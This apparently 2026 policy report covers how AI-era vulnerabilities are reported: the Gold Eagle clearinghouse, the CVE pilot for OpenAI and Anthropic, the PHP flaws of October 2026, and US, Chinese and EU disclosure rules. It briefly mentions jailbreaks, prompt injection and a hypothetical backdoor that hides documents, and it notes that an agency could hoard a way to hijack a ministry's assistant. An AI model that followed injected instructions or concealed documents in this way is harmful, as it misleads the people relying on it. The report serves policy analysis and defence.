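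Supporters of the existing process can also object that a broader scope would bring more reports than anyone could handle. Participants at a forum in July told the CVE Program (2026) that the people who check reports are already short of time, partly because AI tools now produce so many reports. If "flaw" covers every wrong answer, a report of a serious data leak could sit behind thousands of complaints about bad summaries. Longpre and colleagues try to prevent this by asking at the start whether a flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could misuse it, so that the recipient can sort reports before reading them in full.

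The UK's NCSC takes a position between the two camps. In its post on prompt injection, it warns against assuming that the flaw can be fixed in the same way as older flaws with similar names. But in a September 2025 post written with the UK AI Security Institute, it sees value in borrowing from ordinary disclosure, and supports programmes that invite outsiders to report ways around a model's safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to do. It also cautions that these programmes take effort to run and cannot replace sound security inside the company. On this view, a jailbreak deserves a private report and a serious response even if it never gets a CVE number or a complete fix.

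The two camps disagree less than their papers suggest. Two of the people who worked on FLARE-AI are at CERT/CC, and the tool can send reports to CERT/CC and CISA in a format meant to work with CVE records. The existing process is better for a flaw that exposes the ministry's documents, because a vendor can fix the flaw and publish a CVE number. A reworded jailbreak or a tendency to omit documents about a shipyard needs a report with repeated trials, the exact model version and a list of other products that use the same model. With either kind of report, the ministry benefits only if its vendor hears about it, and most AI developers have not publicly committed to passing reports on.

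## What governments do with vulnerability reports

A researcher who finds a flaw in a ministry's AI document assistant can report it to a government as well as to the vendor, and in some places the vendor must by law report it too. Officials may pass the report to whoever can fix the flaw, warn other users, or keep the flaw secret so that their own spies can use it. In 2026 the US government added another place to send such reports, because AI tools had begun to find flaws in ordinary software faster than people could deal with them.

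### How Gold Eagle works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy at the White House), the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep different teams from scanning the same software, find and confirm vulnerabilities, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order gives the clearinghouse no power to require repairs.

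Another part of the order sets up a voluntary scheme in which AI companies let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on how well they can attack computer systems. The scheme doesn't address whether someone could subvert the model itself.

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was already taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not named an agency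 to run it from day to day or explained how it would protect sensitive data. In August, CISA said that it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

According to CISA's August account, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle's software takes in reports produced with AI, checks whether they are valid and merges duplicates. If a report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, the software opens a case in VINCE, the online platform that CERT/CC and CISA already used, and the case then proceeds like any other.

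Paul Ruggiero of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which operates VINCE, gave Cybersecurity Dive a slightly different order of events. He said VINCE itself takes in the reports, and automated tools then rank them for CERT/CC. In both accounts, software sorts the reports first and CERT/CC's staff deal with what remains.

If 40 people use the same AI model to examine the PDF library in the ministry's assistant and find the same bug, the library's volunteer maintainers could receive 40 differently worded reports. Gold Eagle could merge the duplicates and send the maintainers one confirmed report, but only if the 40 people had reported to Gold Eagle and not to the maintainers.

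CISA says Gold Eagle supplements existing disclosure programmes and does not replace them. According to CISA guidance quoted by Mondaq, a researcher who finds a flaw without AI should keep using VINCE, and a company under attack should still report the incident through existing channels.

### Whether it accepts flaws in AI models

The order and CISA both describe AI as the tool that finds flaws reported to Gold Eagle. The order refers only to software vulnerabilities, and CISA refers to "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". Some other descriptions make the clearinghouse sound like a place to report flaws in AI. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says it centralises information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats".

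A bug in LiteLLM or NVIDIA's Triton would fit easily within Gold Eagle's scope, because both are ordinary software used to serve AI models. So would the bug in the PDF library. A model's tendency to follow instructions in hidden text, or to leave out documents about a shipyard, is much less certain to fit, because no public rule for Gold Eagle accepts or excludes such flaws.

The law behind CISA's disclosure work may cover some flaws in a model's behaviour. According to CISA, it defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A prompt injection that gets a model past its restrictions arguably meets that definition, and CERT/CC has already coordinated the disclosure of one jailbreak, Inception. Bias or unreliability alone would not qualify, because neither defeats a security control. For now, someone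 who finds a flaw in a model's behaviour would do better to open a VINCE case directly and explain which control it defeats than to rely on software built to sort bug reports.

### More reports than people to read them

The CVE list grew by 48,171 records in 2025. In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, forecast about 50,000 for the year, while the researcher Jerry Gamblin expected 70,135, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By mid-April the list had gained 18,247 records, or about 174 a day. At that pace it would gain roughly 63,500 over the year, so the forecast of 50,000 already looked too low. Reaching Gamblin's figure would require about 200 new records a day for the rest of the year.

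These are only the flaws that reach publication. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that CISA's own team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time in August 2026, clearly more than it had a year earlier. GitHub, which assigns CVE numbers for many open-source projects, had already published more than 7,000 that year. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said that many AI-generated reports early in the year were wrong. Later ones were mostly valid, but the wrong ones had become so convincing that fixing the supposed bug could take less time than disproving it.

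In April NIST stopped trying to add its own analysis to every CVE record in the National Vulnerability Database. It now analyses only those it considers priorities, such as vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. This is a sensible use of limited staff time, but it affects any ministry whose scanner matches its software against NIST's product lists. If NIST lists no products for a vulnerability in an obscure AI library, the scanner may miss it unless the organisation that issued the CVE number supplied the product details. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes intended to rebuild the wider CVE system.

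The CVE Program's main experiment in response is to make OpenAI and Anthropic temporary numbering authorities, which lets them assign CVE numbers to flaws their models find in certain software. The pilot lasts six months, after which the programme will decide whether to continue it. The programme's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires each company to have a person validate each finding, to supply evidence that others can reproduce, to check for duplicates, and to propose a fix where feasible unless the maintainers don't want one.

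The pilot also limits when the AI companies may issue CVE numbers. They may not issue them for products whose makers are numbering authorities themselves. For other products, they must first tell the maker, who can choose a different authority. After 72 hours, they may assign a number and publish a record if nobody else has. Three days is short for a volunteer maintainer with another job, but a separate rule requires the companies to avoid exposing users before a fix exists, so the 72-hour limit presumably applies to issuing the number and not to repairing the flaw. Like Gold Eagle, the pilot covers flaws that the companies' models find in other products. It does not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to issue CVE numbers for flaws in their own models.

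On 30 July the CVE Program held an online forum about AI and vulnerability discovery, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Gamblin argued that the CVE list exists to name vulnerabilities and grows partly because more organisations now take part, so a longer list does not mean that software has become more dangerous. Robert Hansen, another speaker, pointed out that the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number attackers use.

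Some people who answered the forum's survey said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before, and described backlogs, delayed CVE records and burnout. AI helped them write records and reproduce bugs, but for most this did not make up for the extra volume. A minority reported no meaningful change. The CVE Program treated the survey as a trial run, and people struggling with their workload may have been more eager to attend the forum, so the survey cannot show how common the problem is.

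Gamblin and the survey respondents could all be right, because a user can safely ignore most new vulnerabilities, but somebody has to read each report to find out which ones. Jay Gazlay, the CISA official, said in October that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk. He wants proof that attackers can exploit a flaw before he tells anyone to act. Unless a machine can produce that proof, the work falls on the same overloaded people. Katie Noble, who sits on the CVE Program's board and leads product security response at Intel, doubted in August that the programme could keep up.

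### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The repair of two flaws in PHP was the largest public test so far of how companies and governments coordinate when AI helps to find a flaw. PHP is not part of an AI system, but it is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. In one flaw, PHP ran out of memory while building a piece of data and jumped to its clean-up routine, which treated the half-built data as complete. In the other, PHP kept using data left over from an earlier request after it had freed the memory that held it. An attacker could exploit either flaw with a carefully prepared web request to run code on a server without logging in.

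Researchers at the security company Calif discovered the problem in August with help from an AI model, and Wiz, another security company, found both flaws independently. PHP's maintainers led the repair. OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and other large technology companies spent about two months testing fixes and preparing defences. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI said it and its partners also brought in CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force and foreign governments. That list does not include Gold Eagle, so the case doesn't show whether the clearinghouse works.

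The plan was to release the patches on 22 October and keep everything secret until then. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports the timeline that the PHP Foundation later published of how the secrecy broke down. The table adds times from Amazon and Cloudflare.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws |
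| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers began to spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project published a warning and moved the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare began to filter attacks on the websites it protects |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard released software containing the fix |
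| 21 October, 14:00 | Agreed time for the patches, which came out that afternoon |

The person who posted the CVE numbers was a self-employed consultant with no connection to the companies involved. He apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo. Chainguard, however, knew the agreed time because it had received the patch in advance, like other distributors. The PHP Foundation criticised the company for giving attackers more than six hours to study the fix before most users could install it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, saying he had consulted several researchers and released the fix to everyone, not just customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The early release helped people who use Chainguard's software but put everyone else at some risk.

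TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that Amazon thinks an attacker was behind the attempt on 17 October but doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Someone who already knew about them may have leaked them. The attacker may also have found them independently, since two research teams had done so and PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem for two years but hadn't considered it urgent.

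An embargo becomes harder to keep as more organisations join it. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten organisations and about 63% with 100. The PHP response needed many participants because Linux distributors had to prepare packages and network companies had to write filters. Involving them also helped protect users sooner. Cloudflare's filters were running 11 hours before the official patches and covered its free customers too.

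Governments were most visible after the news became public. The NSA and the UK's NCSC advised organisations to take vulnerable systems offline if they could not patch them quickly. Several public bodies did so, including Dutch government services and London's Metropolitan Police. The Australian Signals Directorate took down cyber.gov.au, where it publishes its security advice.

ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that by mid-November there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Some experts concluded that governments and companies had exaggerated the threat. The attack was harder in practice than in a demonstration because modern systems shuffle where code sits in memory. But the low count may also reflect the filters and the hurried patching, and some intrusions may not have been discovered yet. Old installations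 are a lasting problem. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported. It also reports that PHP's core team consisted of one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

### Who hears first

The PHP maintainers chose whom to tell and when. Other flaws fall under rules that give a government some say in that decision, and these rules have different triggers.

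| Rule | What sets it off | Who hears | Reach to AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | A federal agency learns of a vulnerability that is not public | Other agencies, which decide whether to tell the maker | Broad definition, with exclusions that may cover jailbreaks |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | A company learns of a vulnerability in its own product | The industry ministry, within two days | Software and hardware, with no mention of models |
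| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product | A national response team and the EU's cyber security agency, within 24 hours | Models sold as products or inside them, but not products made only for defence |

The US process applies to flaws that the government finds or buys. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency with such a flaw submits it to a review board that includes the NSA, the CIA, the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Commerce and Treasury. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying or law enforcement against how many people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw. If the members cannot agree, they vote. If they choose disclosure, the government should tell the product's maker within seven business days where possible. The board must reconsider any flaw it keeps secret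 every year.

The government reported disclosing 39 vulnerabilities through this process in 2023, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. It keeps secret how many it withheld, so outsiders can't tell whether it disclosed most of the vulnerabilities it reviewed. The best-known case of a withheld vulnerability predates the charter. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A month later an unknown group published the agency's attack code, and in May the WannaCry attack used that code to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

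A researcher's report would normally bypass the review board. The charter exempts vulnerabilities that researchers find and intend to disclose quickly, and CISA forbids civilian agencies to submit reports from their own disclosure programmes to the board. These rules should keep most reports to Gold Eagle out of the review process. But the June order also directs the clearinghouse to discover vulnerabilities itself, in consultation with the NSA. A flaw that government staff found with a powerful AI model would be much closer to the kind the board reviews, and neither the order nor the White House's launch announcement addresses this. An explicit promise that Gold Eagle will tell the maker about every flaw it confirms would settle the matter and make outsiders more willing to take part.

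AI has also weakened the case for keeping flaws secret. A government that withholds a vulnerability is assuming that nobody else will find it soon. Calif and Wiz both found the PHP flaws within a short time, with help from AI models that many other people can use.

The charter of the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process was not written with language models in mind, but its definition of a vulnerability, a weakness in an information system or its components, is broad enough to include them. The charter excludes misuse of a product's available features and the discovery that a system lacks security features by design. An intelligence agency could argue that a jailbreak or a prompt injection falls under one of these exclusions, since a model is built to follow instructions in text. On that reading, the agency could keep a reliable way to hijack a foreign ministry's AI assistant without submitting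 it to the review board.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that learn of a vulnerability in their own products to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, including the affected versions and technical details. The ministry therefore usually knows about a vulnerability before a patch exists. If a flaw took as long to fix as PHP's, the ministry could know about it for about two months before the public did. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including one run by China's main civilian intelligence service. Their work shows that the intelligence service could get the reports, but not how often it uses them.

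The rules also bar researchers from publishing details before a fix is available unless the authorities agree, and from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. If the rules cover jailbreaks, a Chinese researcher who found one in an American model could tell the model's developer but not CERT/CC, even if the same jailbreak worked on models from five other companies.

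The Alibaba Cloud case shows how seriously China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology takes being told early. In November 2021 one of the company's engineers found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of Java software, and reported it to the maintainers, as coordinated disclosure recommends. In December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

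The rules cover "network products", including software and hardware, and were written before chatbots became popular. They would almost certainly cover a bug in the software that DeepSeek uses to serve its models. The wording is vague enough that Chinese officials could also require DeepSeek to report jailbreaks.

The EU's reporting duty is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability only if they have reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. They send a first warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. The national team that receives the warning normally shares it with counterparts in other affected countries, but can delay this if sharing would be dangerous. European governments therefore don't receive reports of every unpatched flaw, but the flaws they do learn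 about are the most immediately useful to an attacker.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold in the EU and the remote services that software needs to work. An AI model sold as a download or built into a product would be covered. The law generally would not cover a chatbot available only through a website, nor would it cover most models published free of charge outside any business. It also exempts products made exclusively for defence or national security. If the vendor built its assistant only for the ministry, the ministry would have to put a similar duty in the contract. If the vendor adapted a commercial product, the duty would still apply to the commercial version.

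Even where the EU law covers a model, it works poorly for hidden flaws because the duty to report depends on evidence of exploitation. If an attacker had used EchoLeak, the vulnerability that could have sent a company's documents to an outsider, the stolen data would have left traces and triggered the duty. A backdoor that hides documents about a shipyard might never produce the evidence needed to start the 24-hour reporting period.

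### Whether one clearinghouse helps

Supporters of Gold Eagle argue that central handling saves time and spares maintainers from duplicate reports. Katie Moussouris, who has run disclosure programmes for many years, told Cybersecurity Dive that it would be valuable if it confirmed findings before they reached maintainers and sent fixes to everyone affected. It can do less to prevent duplicate searches, because researchers around the world will go on scanning whatever they like. She thinks the realistic gain is stopping government agencies from repeating one another's scans.

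Early warning may be the stronger argument. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared information would help towns and other small operators that cannot investigate flaws themselves. An intelligence agency may also know which products foreign hackers are studying, while a private coordinator usually does not. WaterISAC, through which American water companies share warnings, has joined Gold Eagle and plans to pass relevant findings to its members. Chainguard's Lorenc doubts that anyone will report to the clearinghouse first, but agrees that telling people what to do about a flaw is an important job for government.

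A database of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief. Moussouris asks why a hacker would attack a thousand software projects separately when one break-in could yield all their secrets. The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern. The theft of the NSA's Windows exploit shows that the concern is realistic, since the NSA presumably guards its secrets better than most. At the launch, a senior White House official said that administrators were creating a way to distribute vulnerabilities without leaks. The PHP case suggests that this will be difficult, because the first details there came from people passing on a warning, which good database security would not have prevented. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by deleting technical details once a maker has them, and by sending operators instructions instead of descriptions of the flaw.

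Critics also doubt that enough people remain to do the work. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security company Corridor, says Congress gave this job to CISA, and the administration then cut the agency's staff and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. He would rebuild CISA and close the clearinghouse. Moussouris thinks CERT/CC has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She adds that Treasury has no experience of coordinating vulnerabilities and lacks the trust of the people who report them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order relies on existing budgets, and Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year.

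CISA is turning to automation to handle vulnerability reports. Gazlay said on 28 October that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting them as they arrive. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads the agency's vulnerability response, said in August that she wanted to reserve her staff for the most important cases. She also said the CVE Program was financially sound, which people had doubted since CISA's contract with MITRE to run the programme nearly lapsed in April 2025.

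Automation would have to be very good to make up for a shortage of analysts. Suppose 200,000 reports arrive in a year and software correctly handles 95% of them. Analysts would still have to handle the other 10,000, and if each stays open for 90 days, about 2,500 will be open at any time, more than six times the load CISA's team had in August. The software would also have to avoid discarding serious reports, and several speakers at the July forum warned that AI models misjudge severity and can fail without any clear sign.

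Companies also have reason to hesitate before reporting an unrepaired flaw to the government, because the report could expose them to lawsuits or action by regulators. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information gives them some protection, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The senior White House official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. Contracts could replace part of that protection, though each company would have to negotiate its own.

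Moussouris wants a baseline set now because without one nobody will know whether Gold Eagle helped. For the ministry, the most useful measure would be the time from a report to a patch installed on its own servers. The number of reports processed could rise into the hundreds of thousands without shortening that time.
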